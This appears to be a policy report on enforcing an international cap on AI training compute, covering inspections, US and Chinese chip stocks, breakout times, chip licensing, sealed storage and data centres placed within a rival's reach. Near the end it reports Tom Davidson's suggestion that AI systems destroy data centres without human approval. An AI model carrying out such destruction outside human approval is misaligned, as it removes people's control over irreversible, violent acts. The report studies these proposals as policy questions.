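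Acting before the evidence is clear risks a mistaken accusation. In 2002 the American government claimed that aluminium tubes bought by Iraq were for centrifuges. After the invasion in 2003, investigators concluded that the tubes were for conventional rockets and that Iraq had not restarted its nuclear programme. Evidence of a hidden AI project could easily be as ambiguous, since a building full of chips might be running weather forecasts or permitted AI services. After a mistaken accusation, governments may demand stronger proof the next time, even if the violation is real.

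### Inspections and military secrets

More intrusive inspections would resolve many of these doubts, but they can also make the inspected country less safe. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that this trade-off explains why states seldom agree to limit their weapons. Inspections have to reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that a rival could use the information to attack it. If no level of inspection meets both conditions, the states keep arming even though both would prefer a deal.

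Iraq in the 1990s is one of the main cases. Its leaders feared that inspections would reveal weaknesses to their enemies, and the fear had some basis. American intelligence used the UN inspection mission to eavesdrop on the Iraqi government, and American and British aircraft bombed Iraq in December 1998. Iraq therefore had a reason to obstruct inspectors even when it no longer had the weapons they were looking for, and outsiders took the obstruction as evidence of guilt.

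The trade-off looks milder for civilian data centres. Inspectors can count chips without reading model weights, and Baker and colleagues propose methods for checking what the chips have done while keeping models, data and code confidential. The trade-off is more severe for hidden sites, because a government might well put one on a military base or in an intelligence facility. Inspectors would then have to search places that hold unrelated secrets, including the locations and defences of weapons the country relies on to deter an attack.

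As a compromise, the parties could agree in advance that inspectors may check a building only for large numbers of chips and the power and cooling they require, and that the host may cover up other equipment. This would probably work for a site with 10,000 chips, which needs about 10 megawatts. It would be much less convincing for 100 chips, because inspectors might have to open every room and cabinet, and few governments would let a rival do that on a military base.

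## Breakout capacity of the United States and China

The United States has about seven times as much AI computing power as China, and its lead in new chips is even larger. Both countries have enough computing power to train a 10^26 FLOP model within weeks if they openly left a compute cap. The American lead would matter much more if training a dangerous model took a hundred times as much computation.

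### Chips in place and in production

Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, while five American companies owned more than 70%, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. A separate count based on customs records, summarised in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, found that 72% of the compute sold since 2022 is located in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips.

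Google's 5 million H100-equivalents were about a quarter of the total, which implies that companies had bought about 20 million worldwide. Based on the customs shares, roughly 14 million of these were in the United States and 2 million in China. The Chinese figure fits the earlier estimate that 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents were about a third of the country's compute.

The gap in production is wider. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to produce 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, against 23 million for Nvidia. Half of the 1.5 million Huawei chips in that forecast use slower memory and are better suited to one stage of running models than to training them. Another 430,000 depend on foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's output could stay at around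 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Other Chinese companies also supply AI chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent* puts deliveries by all Chinese makers at 1.65 million chips, about twice Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's 2025 production.

Nvidia depends on foreign factories, so a crisis over Taiwan could cut off the American supply of chips. Even so, Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruptions in the chip supply chain.

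American export policy could change China's stock of AI chips faster than Chinese factories can. In January 2026 the US government began considering licences for Nvidia's H200, a chip about as fast as the H100 but with more memory. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that the rule could permit up to a million exports, more than Huawei's output for the year. Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that the government tightened controls in November, with new rules requiring overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies to identify their users. China could not count on chips rented overseas in an open breakout anyway, because the host country could switch them off.

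### Power, expertise and state control

Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia holds about 81,000 H100-equivalents and supplies them with 170 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. At that rate, 100,000 H100-equivalents would need 210 megawatts excluding cooling, compared with about 140 megawatts including cooling for 100,000 Nvidia H100s. A breakout on Chinese chips would therefore need at least 50% more electricity than one on H100s.

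China may find that electricity more easily than the United States would. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* says that China is already better than America at deploying most kinds of infrastructure. A commenter on *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix* thinks China could overtake the United States in compute after 2030, when American power shortages may worsen and China may be making its own advanced lithography machines. Easier access to electricity matters mainly in a long competition or for new sites, since existing sites already have power.

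The United States has the advantage in very large single sites. Horinger has 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. At 40% utilisation, Horinger would take 36 days to perform 10^26 FLOP, while Colossus 2 would take 2.5 days.

Chinese chips may fall short of 40%. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes their software as bug-prone and poorly documented, and expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for training while they can get them. Chinese developers can probably train large models on domestic hardware if they have to. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines a claim by the delivery company Meituan that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips.

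Both countries have the expertise. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), citing The Economist, ranks both as leaders in top AI research, and CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* notes that DeepSeek's technical team trained almost entirely in China. American companies still have the strongest models. DeepSeek's January 2025 models were roughly comparable to the best American models from mid-2024. According to the proposal to destroy model weights, open models, the best of which are Chinese, were six to eight months behind in September 2026.

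To pool the country's chips, the American government would mainly have to deal with a handful of companies. It could use the Defense Production Act, which lets it put its own orders first. It invoked the act more than 100 times during the Covid pandemic. The companies would probably resist losing their most valuable assets, perhaps in court. China's government has more practice at directing the industry. It presses data centres to buy Chinese chips, and *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) describes a national programme for planning where computing capacity goes.

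### How long each country would take

If each government could connect a quarter of its chips on fast networks, the United States would have 3.5 million H100-equivalents and China 500,000. The table allows a week for preparation and uses the same assumptions about post-training as the earlier estimates for open breakout. It leaves out experiments and assumes both countries have equally good methods.

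| Training compute | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 8 days | 15 days |
| 10^27 FLOP | 18 days | 82 days |
| 10^28 FLOP | 4 months | 2 years |

The American times are optimistic, because a training run gains less and less from additional chips. The American lead in chips would hardly matter if both countries had to spend four months rewiring their sites, since reaching 10^26 FLOP would then take the United States 121 days and China 128.

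Uncertainty about the compute requirement affects breakout time more than the difference in chips does. China's estimate rises from two weeks in the first row to two years in the last, whereas having as many chips as the United States would shorten its time by at most a factor of seven. Better methods could also make up for that factor, cutting the required compute sevenfold in 13 months if efficiency improves sixfold a year, or in 21 months if it improves threefold.

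For now, China's methods probably add to its disadvantage. At the sixfold rate, a country whose methods are seven months behind needs almost three times as much compute. A model that took the United States 10^27 FLOP would then take China about 3 × 10^27, and China's breakout time would rise from 82 days to about 230.

In July 2025, Berg and Ho forecast that an American national project could combine 27 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027 for a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP, about 500 times the largest at the time. The run would take 100 days, assuming 8-bit arithmetic, which roughly doubles the chips' speed. At the same speed per chip, China's entire stock of AI chips from the end of 2025 would need nearly four years. Berg and Ho assumed spending of about $244 billion a year, the same share of the economy as the Apollo programme at its peak. They calculated that the chips would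 need 7.4 gigawatts, which gas plants already planned for 2027 could supply.

The forecast of chip numbers now looks low. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. If the American stock grew at that rate from 14 million chips, it passed 27 million in the second half of 2026. Combining those chips is the harder part, and nobody has tried it. Berg and Ho also warn that a war over Taiwan could interrupt the chip supply just when a government most wanted such a project.

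### How a follower catches up

A country that is behind in methods can copy many of them, and a published design saves it many experiments. DeepSeek published techniques that greatly reduced the compute its models needed. American university researchers reproduced some of the results, and American companies began adapting the techniques for their own models, according to CSIS. Some of the ideas were new, but American companies had already found others and kept them secret.

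Finished models also spread. Hsiao (2026) points out in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent American developers now build products on Chinese open models.

Distillation lets a follower learn even from a model whose design is secret. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. A developer pays for each difficult answer once and can then reuse it.

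In September 2026 the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the country's cybersecurity agency accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* lists DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies alleged that Moonshot had taken millions of exchanges from American models and Z.ai billions of tokens. They described fraudulent accounts and chains of intermediaries that hid where requests came from, and considered distillation the core of the companies' development strategy. They judged that the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns but did not accuse it of directing them. A Chinese embassy spokesman called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's progress in AI.

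Reuters then reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and official documents. The resulting article, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026), confirms that distillation has moved from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. A US official said that Washington sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Other researchers have shown that DeepSeek's published techniques work, which gives the second view some support, but neither side gave figures for how much distillation contributed.

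The answer affects China's breakout time because American companies could try to cut off access to their models as soon as a breakout began. China would then fall behind more quickly if the official is right, but would lose little if the other two are. Either way, it would keep whatever its models had already learned.

### How Plan A would change the balance

Plan A would deliberately narrow the gap between the United States and China. In the scenario, the United States has 80% of the world's compute before the deal, China 8% and other countries 12%. By 2040, the United States has 35%, China 20% and other countries 45%, according to Forethought.

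The American advantage over China in compute falls from ten to one to less than two to one. According to Forethought, the AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion five times faster, slightly less than the sixfold figure used earlier. At that rate, China's intelligence explosion would go from being about five times slower than the American one to about one and a half times slower. Forethought calculates that the world's total compute grows about ten-thousandfold between 2030 and 2040, so the American stock would be some 4,400 times its earlier size and the Chinese stock 25,000 times.

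In Forethought's critique, Tom Davidson objects that this would leave China much better placed to win a race if the deal failed. China would have nearly caught up in compute, and it would have the best methods because companies must publish them. Each country also keeps a reserve in the old proportions, so destroying the data centres built under the deal would restore the United States' ten-to-one advantage. But China would keep the published methods and probably the latest chip technology, and could use its industrial strength to rebuild faster. Davidson fears that a decisive Chinese victory would probably lead to a single global dictator. He still thinks Plan A reduces the risk of AI takeover by more than it increases the risk of such a dictatorship, but he would like a version that better preserves the current balance.

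China might refuse terms that made its inferiority permanent, though the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 suggests that a weaker power may accept such terms for a while. Japan agreed to three-fifths of the battleship tonnage allowed to either the United States or Britain, then gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the treaty.

China's willingness to accept a deal would depend partly on what it expected to happen without one. If its chip production fell further behind Nvidia's, as Epoch AI predicts, a guaranteed tenth of the world's compute might look attractive. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* instead assumes that China's share, measured by power use, will rise from 11% to about 15% by 2031. If China expected its share to grow, it would want better terms or would wait.

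### Equal, proportional and breakout-based limits

The table compares three ways of setting limits on chips. It assumes that the United States needs 10^26 FLOP to train a dangerous model and that China needs three times as much because its methods are older. The times cover only final training, not preparation.

| Rule | US chips | Chinese chips | US time | Chinese time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each keeps 5% of its stock | 700,000 | 100,000 | 5 days | 113 days |
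| Equal numbers of chips | 100,000 | 100,000 | 38 days | 113 days |
| Equal breakout times | 100,000 | 300,000 | 38 days | 38 days |

Proportional limits are easiest for the United States to accept because both countries give up the same share of their compute. They also preserve the largest difference in breakout time, so China would have much less time to respond to an American violation than the United States would have if China broke the limits.

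Equal numbers of chips are simple and look fair, but they would require the United States to give up more than 99% of its stock and China 95%. The MIRI draft sets the same ceiling on training for every country but does not equalise their stocks of chips, so a country with seven times as many chips could still break out up to seven times faster. MIRI counts the loss of the American technological lead among the drawbacks of its proposal and accepts it because it considers a race more dangerous.

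Limits based on equal breakout times address the danger most directly but are the hardest to negotiate. American voters might not accept an agreement that gave China three times as many chips. Each government would also have a reason to hide its best methods, since a country that seemed backward would receive a larger allowance. Publishing all methods, as Plan A requires, would remove this reason, and equal numbers of chips would then give roughly equal training times. But near-equality could also make both governments more anxious to move first in a crisis.

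Equal chip stocks would soon diverge after an agreement collapsed if the factories were still running. At the output expected for 2026, Nvidia would produce another 100,000 H100-equivalents in less than two days, while Huawei would need about six weeks. Limits meant to equalise breakout times would therefore also have to cover chip production.

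## Physical measures that slow a return to frontier training

A party that openly abandoned a cap could train a 10^26 FLOP model in about 45 days if it had 100,000 connected chips and a finished design. An agreement can lengthen that time by changing how operators connect, store or unlock chips, without destroying any of them. It can also put data centres where a rival could shut them down or seize them.

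### Small groups and slow connections

Training is harder to spread out than running a model, because all the chips have to work from the same weights. In the earlier example of a trillion-weight model, separate halls exchange two terabytes of corrections after every ten seconds of computing. A group of 128 chips running the model at 10% utilisation produces about 6,400 tokens a second, or roughly 200 kilobits per second as text, which an old home broadband line could carry.

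*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes a limit based on this difference. Operators would keep the fast links inside a group of, for example, 128 chips and leave only a slow link to the outside. The limit would require minor changes to existing technology and physical access for inspectors, who would not need to read any code. Such a group would need 226 days to reach 10^24 FLOP by itself, and about 62 years to reach 10^26.

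The MIRI draft treats chips as one cluster, and counts them together towards the 16-chip threshold, if the combined connection between their servers exceeds 25 gigabits per second. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains that this speed is slower than the links in AI data centres but faster than almost any internet connection elsewhere. A standard server with eight H100s has ports for 3,200 gigabits per second.

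Better distributed training weakens the limit by letting each site work alone for longer between exchanges. The table shows the share of time that chips in the example would spend computing.

| Connection | Exchange after every step | After 100 steps | After 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 gigabits per second | 1.5% | 61% | 99% |
| 1 gigabit per second | 0.06% | 6% | 86% |
| 10 megabits per second | Under 0.001% | 0.06% | 6% |

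At 25 gigabits per second, a run that would take 29 days in one hall takes about five years if the sites exchange corrections after every step, but only 48 days if they exchange them after every 100. These figures leave out the learning that a developer loses by exchanging less often. The last column goes far beyond what Google DeepMind tried in the experiments described earlier. But developers can also compress the corrections. A limit of 10 megabits per second would be much harder to get around with these methods and would still leave about 50 times the capacity that the text output needs, though it would rule out most video. Inspectors would also have to watch for storage drives that staff carry between sites.

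In April 2026 MIRI amended its draft to limit each unmonitored cluster to 1,280 gigabytes of memory, the amount in 16 H100s. In a common setup, training a model takes about 16 bytes per weight and running one takes two or fewer, so 1,280 gigabytes is enough to train a model of about 80 billion weights or to run one of 640 billion. The old definition limited only computing power, and older chips have a lot of memory for their speed. About 50 of Nvidia's A100s would have stayed within it while holding some 4,000 gigabytes. MIRI simulated secret training over the internet and found that the memory limit nearly doubles the cost and requires five times as many sites. The simulation extrapolates from much smaller experiments, so the exact factors are uncertain.

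These thresholds apply outside monitored facilities. To slow an open breakout, an agreement would need similar limits inside them, where most of the chips would be. The delay would then depend on whether the fast networking equipment had been removed. If a slow device sits between groups of chips in the same hall, staff could bypass it within days. If the parties have removed the switches and optical cables, rewiring might take the four months estimated earlier. Inspectors and cameras in the building would quickly detect either the bypass or the rewiring, but satellites would not.

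Keeping chips in separate buildings adds more time. A violator with 100,000 chips would have to move 12,500 servers to a single site. Unless a suitable site was already standing empty, building one would add at least four months and probably more than 16. Outsiders could see the construction and the new cooling equipment.

### Chips that can run models but not train them

Restricting the chip itself is harder to reverse than removing a cable. Designers could leave out the fast network ports, extra memory and more precise arithmetic that training normally uses. A stricter design could build one model's weights into the circuits, so the chip could run only that model. A violator would then need different chips, which would take about seven months to arrive even if factories could start on them immediately.

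This approach leaves a gap for reinforcement learning. A violator could use restricted chips to generate attempts at problems, and far fewer ordinary chips to update the weights. Sending the new weights to each site would take 11 minutes at 25 gigabits per second, but 18 days at 10 megabits per second. Unless the connections between sites are also very slow, restricted chips therefore do more to stop a violator from training a new model than from improving one it has kept.

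Existing chips would need an added device. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a secure processor that controls which other chips an AI chip can communicate with, inside an enclosure that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it. In November 2024, the paper estimated that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips, but it warned that most of the verification methods it covered still needed years of research.

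### Chips that stop without a licence

Under offline licensing, a chip does a set amount of work and then needs a new code from an outside authority. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) says that a chip whose licence has run out would shut down or work at reduced capacity. The chip needs no internet connection, since people can carry the codes to it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) presents licensing as a way to pause hardware that companies have already installed.

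The quickest version would use firmware, the basic software built into a chip. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) estimates that existing chips with certain common security features might support it within a year. An attacker with physical access could defeat it, although doing so reliably on thousands of chips might be difficult and require expensive equipment.

A sturdier version would need new chips. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes building thousands of small security circuits into each processor. Each circuit generates a random number, which the operator sends to the authority. The authority signs the number with a secret key, and the circuit checks the signature before increasing the amount of work it allows the processor to do. When that allowance runs out, the circuit blocks a simple but essential operation, such as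 routing data. An attacker would have to disable most of the circuits without damaging the processor around them. Ten thousand circuits would take up about 0.5% of an H100's area.

This design mainly targets a secret private project with about $1 billion. A national government that possesses the chips is harder to stop, especially if its own companies helped design or make them. Other governments would want to audit the design and take apart a sample of finished chips. They would also have to protect the signing key, because anyone who stole it could issue unlimited licences. Splitting the key among several parties reduces that risk. It also deals with a problem specific to open breakout, which is that a violator could order a signing authority on its own territory to keep issuing licences.

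The length of each licence determines how much work a violator can do after the authority stops issuing licences. With 100,000 chips, a one-day licence allows about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, more than three times the MIRI draft's general limit. A 30-day licence allows a complete pre-training run of 10^26 FLOP. But if licences are very short, a communications failure could halt lawful work. Petrie suggests making them last for days, so that operators have time to restore contact.

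### Sealed storage and the nuclear record

The parties could also take chips out of service and store them under seals and cameras. Suppose a party with 100,000 chips seals 90,000 of them. Pre-training on the remaining 10,000 would take 290 days, so a violator would break the seals. The other parties would know at once, but reinstalling the chips might take only a month if the hall, power supply and network were still in place.

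North Korea reversed an eight-year freeze of this kind in about half a year. Under a 1994 agreement with the United States, it shut down its reactor at Yongbyon and stored about 8,000 spent fuel rods under IAEA seals. In December 2002 it removed the seals and expelled the inspectors. The reactor was running again about two months later, and North Korea later claimed to have finished extracting the rods' plutonium by mid-2003.

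Iran took longer. Under the JCPOA it put about 13,000 centrifuges into monitored storage at Natanz, including around 1,000 of the more advanced IR-2m model. In December 2020 Iran's parliament ordered 1,000 IR-2m machines installed within three months. By late 2021 about that many were enriching uranium at Natanz, despite sabotage there in April.

Iran has not recovered the original reactor at Arak, which could have produced plutonium. Workers removed the core vessel in January 2016 and filled its openings with concrete. Three years later Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of Iran's nuclear agency, said Iran had secretly bought duplicates of some of the reactor's tubes. Even so, the reactor had not started when Israel bombed it in June 2025. The concrete does not explain the whole delay, because Iran had also agreed to rebuild the reactor to a different design.

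Equipment that leaves the country is harder still to recover. Libya gave up its nuclear programme in December 2003, and American aircraft flew its centrifuge parts to Tennessee the following month. Libya never restarted the programme. For AI, the parties could leave sealed chips in the country and store the network switches abroad, provided they also looked for spare switches. A violator would then have to replace the switches before the chips were much use for training.

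### Data centres within a rival's reach

Some proposals rely on a rival's ability to destroy the chips. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which states threaten sabotage to deter one another from seeking AI dominance. It recommends building data centres away from cities, so that an attack would endanger fewer people.

Plan A would build this vulnerability into the agreement, under the name "mutually assured compute destruction". The measure would apply to data centres built after the deal, which would otherwise make a breakdown more dangerous. Forethought calculates that the added compute would make an intelligence explosion 25 times faster by 2033 and about 600 times faster by 2040. An explosion that would have taken a year would then take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

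Under the plan, new American chips would need regular codes from China to keep working, and new Chinese chips would need codes from the United States. Because governments might not trust the codes, the United States would also build its new data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and China would build its own in Canada. If the deal collapsed, each country could seize the other's sites. In the interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo expects that staff would destroy their own chips before letting a rival capture them. He considers this less likely to start a world war than missile strikes on data centres near Washington.

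The host countries would have to agree. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, thezvi quotes a reader who cannot imagine Canadian voters letting China build thousands of data centres. Thezvi does not think this is an especially hard part of the plan if the money is good enough. Responding to the same doubt, Kokotajlo says other countries could take Canada's place. He thinks many would want the role, because it would bring them money, a view of the research and some power over the chips. But that power would also mean a host could destroy the data centres for reasons of its own.

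### Detecting, destroying and choosing to destroy

In Forethought's critique of the scheme, Tom Davidson raises three challenges. The first is detecting a violation in time, since a few days might be enough for the violator to finish, or to copy its weights and methods elsewhere before it loses its data centres. The violator could also use millions of AI workers to look for flaws in the monitoring, so Davidson suggests that AI systems everywhere should refuse such work.

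Kokotajlo answers that Plan A's public research logs would reveal a violation at once, whereas under monthly audits a company could misbehave as soon as the auditors left. This deals well with delays in detection, but not with falsified logs. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Arnold, 2025) makes the related argument that proponents of mutual assured AI malfunction underestimate how hard it is to observe a rival's progress.

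Davidson's second challenge is destroying the chips in time. A violator could secretly disable the code mechanism beforehand and fly in troops to defend the sites. Davidson proposes banning a country's armed forces from the area around its own data centres. The codes would also have to expire before an intelligence explosion was over. A code that lasts one day is short compared with the two weeks an explosion might take in 2033, but by 2040 the explosion could finish before the code expired.

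More participants make the problem harder. If Europe caught up, it might put some data centres within American reach and others within Chinese reach. The United States would then need China's help to stop Europe, and China and Europe could act together against the United States. Kokotajlo accepts that negotiations over who can destroy which data centres might fail.

Davidson worries most that a government might not use its power to destroy the other side's data centres. Nuclear deterrence works because each side expects retaliation if it attacks. Here, the same expectation would discourage the victim of a violation from responding. If the United States broke the deal, China could destroy American data centres only by accepting the loss of its own. China would also fall further behind, since the old American advantage in compute would return. To prevent rapid rebuilding, the two sides would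 also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then might make up most of the economy. As a possible remedy, Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems carry out the destruction without human approval.

Kokotajlo agrees that the costs would be enormous and considers this useful, because a government would then act only to prevent something worse and would handle lesser disputes with tariffs and ordinary diplomacy. He also grants that the United States might announce a safe route to superintelligence and go ahead while other countries, only partly convinced, did nothing. He still prefers this to the present race, because the world would have had years to study the risk. His reply depends on governments judging that risk well, and he names poor decisions by regulators as his greatest concern about the plan.

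In the online discussion of the AI Futures Project's plan, a critic objected that it has no procedure for settling disputes before they lead to destruction. Radar can detect missiles in flight, but to judge whether a training method is dangerous, governments would have to rely on experts who disagree. The critic also feared that a country less dependent on AI chips might destroy everyone's to gain an economic advantage. A co-author replied that the team had debated how much structure to include, would welcome a better design, and considered transparency with mutual vulnerability an improvement even without one. Friedman adds in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that exposed data centres could tempt a rival to seize them, or to destroy them after a false alarm.

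Germany's western frontier after the First World War shows both kinds of failure. The Treaty of Versailles barred German troops from the Rhineland, which left the country's industrial west open to France. France and Belgium used that exposure to occupy the Ruhr in 1923 over unpaid reparations. When Germany violated the treaty by sending troops into the Rhineland in March 1936, France did not use force.

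### Time added and readiness

The table ranks the measures by how much they would delay a violator with 100,000 declared chips and a finished design. The times are rough estimates, because nobody has tried any of these measures on AI chips under an agreement. The estimates for measures that require new chips assume that factories can start making them at once.

| Measure | Delay | What others would notice | Readiness |
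|---|---|---|---|
| Rival destroys data centres and chip factories | 3 years or more | The violation itself, if monitoring works | Needs new sites and willing host countries |
| Rival destroys data centres only | 7 months or more | The same | The same |
| Chips stored abroad | 7 months or more | An attempt to seize them | Available now |
| Chips designed only to run models, or with built-in licence circuits | Up to 7 months or more | Orders for unrestricted chips | Years away, and only for new chips |
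| Groups of chips in separate buildings | 4 to 16 months or more | Construction and moving servers | Technology available, relocation slow |
| Fast network equipment removed | Up to 4 months | Work inside monitored halls | Available now, with access for inspectors |
| Chips sealed at home | About 1 month | Broken seals | Available now |
| Firmware licences | Unknown | Chips that stop requesting licences | About a year |

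A violator can work on several obstacles at once, so the total delay can be shorter than the sum of the individual delays. If the parties sealed the chips and removed the network equipment from the same building, one team could reinstall the chips while another laid cables, and the total delay would still be about four months. Delays add up only when one job has to wait for another. A violator that had to make new chips could not start testing them at full scale until the network was ready, but it could build the network during the seven months before the chips arrived.

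## Setting national chip limits from a minimum breakout time

The JCPOA's negotiators started from a breakout time of one year and worked back to limits on centrifuges and uranium. Negotiators of a compute cap could similarly use the training-time formula to calculate the most chips a country could hold and still need at least a year to train a dangerous model. The resulting limit is thousands of chips, while the United States and China have millions.

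### Inverting the training-time formula

Solved for the number of chips, the formula is

N = F / (T × p × u × 86,400)

T is now the minimum breakout time in days. As before, F is the training compute, p is each chip's peak speed and u is the utilisation. At 40% utilisation, one H100-equivalent performs about 1.26 × 10^22 FLOP in a year. If training a dangerous model takes 10^26 FLOP, a minimum breakout time of one year therefore limits a country to about 8,000 H100-equivalents.

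| Minimum breakout time | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3,200 | 32,000 | 320,000 |
| 1 year | 800 | 8,000 | 80,000 |
| 2 years | 400 | 4,000 | 40,000 |
| 3 years | 260 | 2,600 | 26,000 |

The middle column is only an illustration, since nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model takes, and an error in F changes the limit by the same factor.

Better methods lower the limit every year. The next table keeps the minimum at one year and starts from 10^26 FLOP.

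| Years of progress | Threefold a year | Sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7,900 | 7,900 |
| 1 | 2,600 | 1,300 |
| 2 | 880 | 220 |
| 3 | 290 | 37 |

After about three and a half years at the sixfold rate, the limit reaches 16 chips, the cluster size that the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored.

Methods can also improve while a breakout is under way, which matters more for longer minimums. As explained earlier, a violator finishes soonest by waiting until the run would take 1/g years and then starting, where g is the continuous rate of progress. If the minimum T (now in years) is longer than 1/g, the largest safe stock is

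N = (F / r) × g × e^(1 − gT)

where r is the FLOP that one chip performs in a year. For a three-year minimum, this gives 880 chips at threefold annual progress and 180 at sixfold, instead of the 2,600 in the first table. Each extra year on the minimum cuts the permitted stock by a factor of three or six, so a long breakout time is achievable only if the agreement also slows research.

### What the limit means for present stocks

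At the end of 2025, about 14 million H100-equivalents were in the United States and 2 million were in China. A limit of 8,000 is 0.06% of the American stock and 0.4% of the Chinese stock. Google DeepMind alone had between 1 million and 2.5 million, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*. At the rate Broadcom was shipping Google's chips in the third quarter of 2026, it would deliver 8,000 H100-equivalents in about nine hours. The American stock would satisfy a one-year minimum breakout time only if training a dangerous model took at least about 2 × 10^29 FLOP.

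A country that accepted such a limit would give up nearly all its AI services. At 10% utilisation, one H100 produces about 50 tokens a second from a trillion-parameter model, which is enough for one user at a time. With 8,000 chips, the country could serve about 8,000 people at once.

*Article VII*, part of a draft treaty that accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, discusses this tradeoff. It says that destroying chips would lengthen breakout time as long as algorithms did not improve, because a violator would first have to learn to make chips, which is slow and conspicuous. But it argues that tracking chips and checking their use is feasible, so the longer breakout time is not clearly worth losing the chips. Letting members keep their chips also gives countries a reason to join.

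With stocks this large, the number of chips hardly affects breakout time. China's 2 million chips could perform 10^26 FLOP in about 35 hours if a network connected them all, and a tenth of them would need two weeks. If physical measures added seven months, breakout would take about seven months with all the chips and seven and a half with a tenth of them. A chip limit adds much time only if it reduces the stock to tens of thousands. Above that level, nearly all the delay has to come from networks, licences or the location of the chips.

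### Corrections to the limit

The table changes one assumption at a time, starting from 10^26 FLOP and a one-year minimum.

| Assumption | Chips allowed |
|---|---|
| Pre-training only, 40% utilisation | 8,000 |
| 8-bit arithmetic at 50% utilisation | 3,200 |
| A tenth of the FLOP goes to reinforcement learning | 10,000 |
| Violator repeats a full research programme at OpenAI's ratio | 107,000 |
| Physical measures add 4 months | 12,000 |
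| Physical measures add 11 months | 95,000 |
| Ten allies pool their chips | 800 each |
| Violator has a hidden site with 10,000 chips | None |

Article V of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* assumes the 8-bit figures and describes them as realistic but optimistic. A treaty body should probably use them, since it has to plan for a competent violator.

Experiments make the largest difference, but negotiators should be wary of counting on them, because a developer could finish its experiments before leaving the agreement, perhaps lawfully, and keep the design. The same problem affects rules about how companies use their chips. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that AI companies disclose how they divide their compute. In its example, a company cuts the share used to improve capabilities from about two-thirds to 20% and uses more to serve customers. This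 would slow lawful progress, but the company could reverse the change within days, so it would add almost nothing to breakout time.

Hidden chips count against the limit too, since one undiscovered site with 10,000 chips could finish the run within the year by itself. Counting errors are just as serious. If inspectors missed 1.5% of China's 2 million chips, the share that Plan A expects to go untraced, they would miss 30,000 chips, nearly four times the limit.

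Allies that pool their chips create a similar gap. Ten countries with 8,000 chips each could finish in about five weeks if they moved the chips to one place or trained over slow connections. A limit would therefore have to apply to a whole alliance, and negotiators would have to guess which countries might act together years later. They would also have to decide whether chips a country rents abroad count towards its total.

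The unit of measurement also matters, because H100-equivalents usually measure arithmetic speed, and newer chips have improved more at running AI agents than at arithmetic. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. A country that replaced old chips with new ones could stay at its limit and still run many more AI researchers.

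### A target of two to three years

The proposal published before the US–China summit of September 2026, which includes the plan to destroy model weights described earlier, sets a breakout target but does not derive a chip limit from it. Its author rejects three simpler rules: freezing capabilities at today's frontier, banning everything above a dangerous level, and capping chips or training runs alone. The proposal would instead permit only models from which a skilled, well-funded team would need at least two to three years to reach a dangerous capability, defined as an AI's ability to improve itself without human help or to help someone carry out a biological attack.

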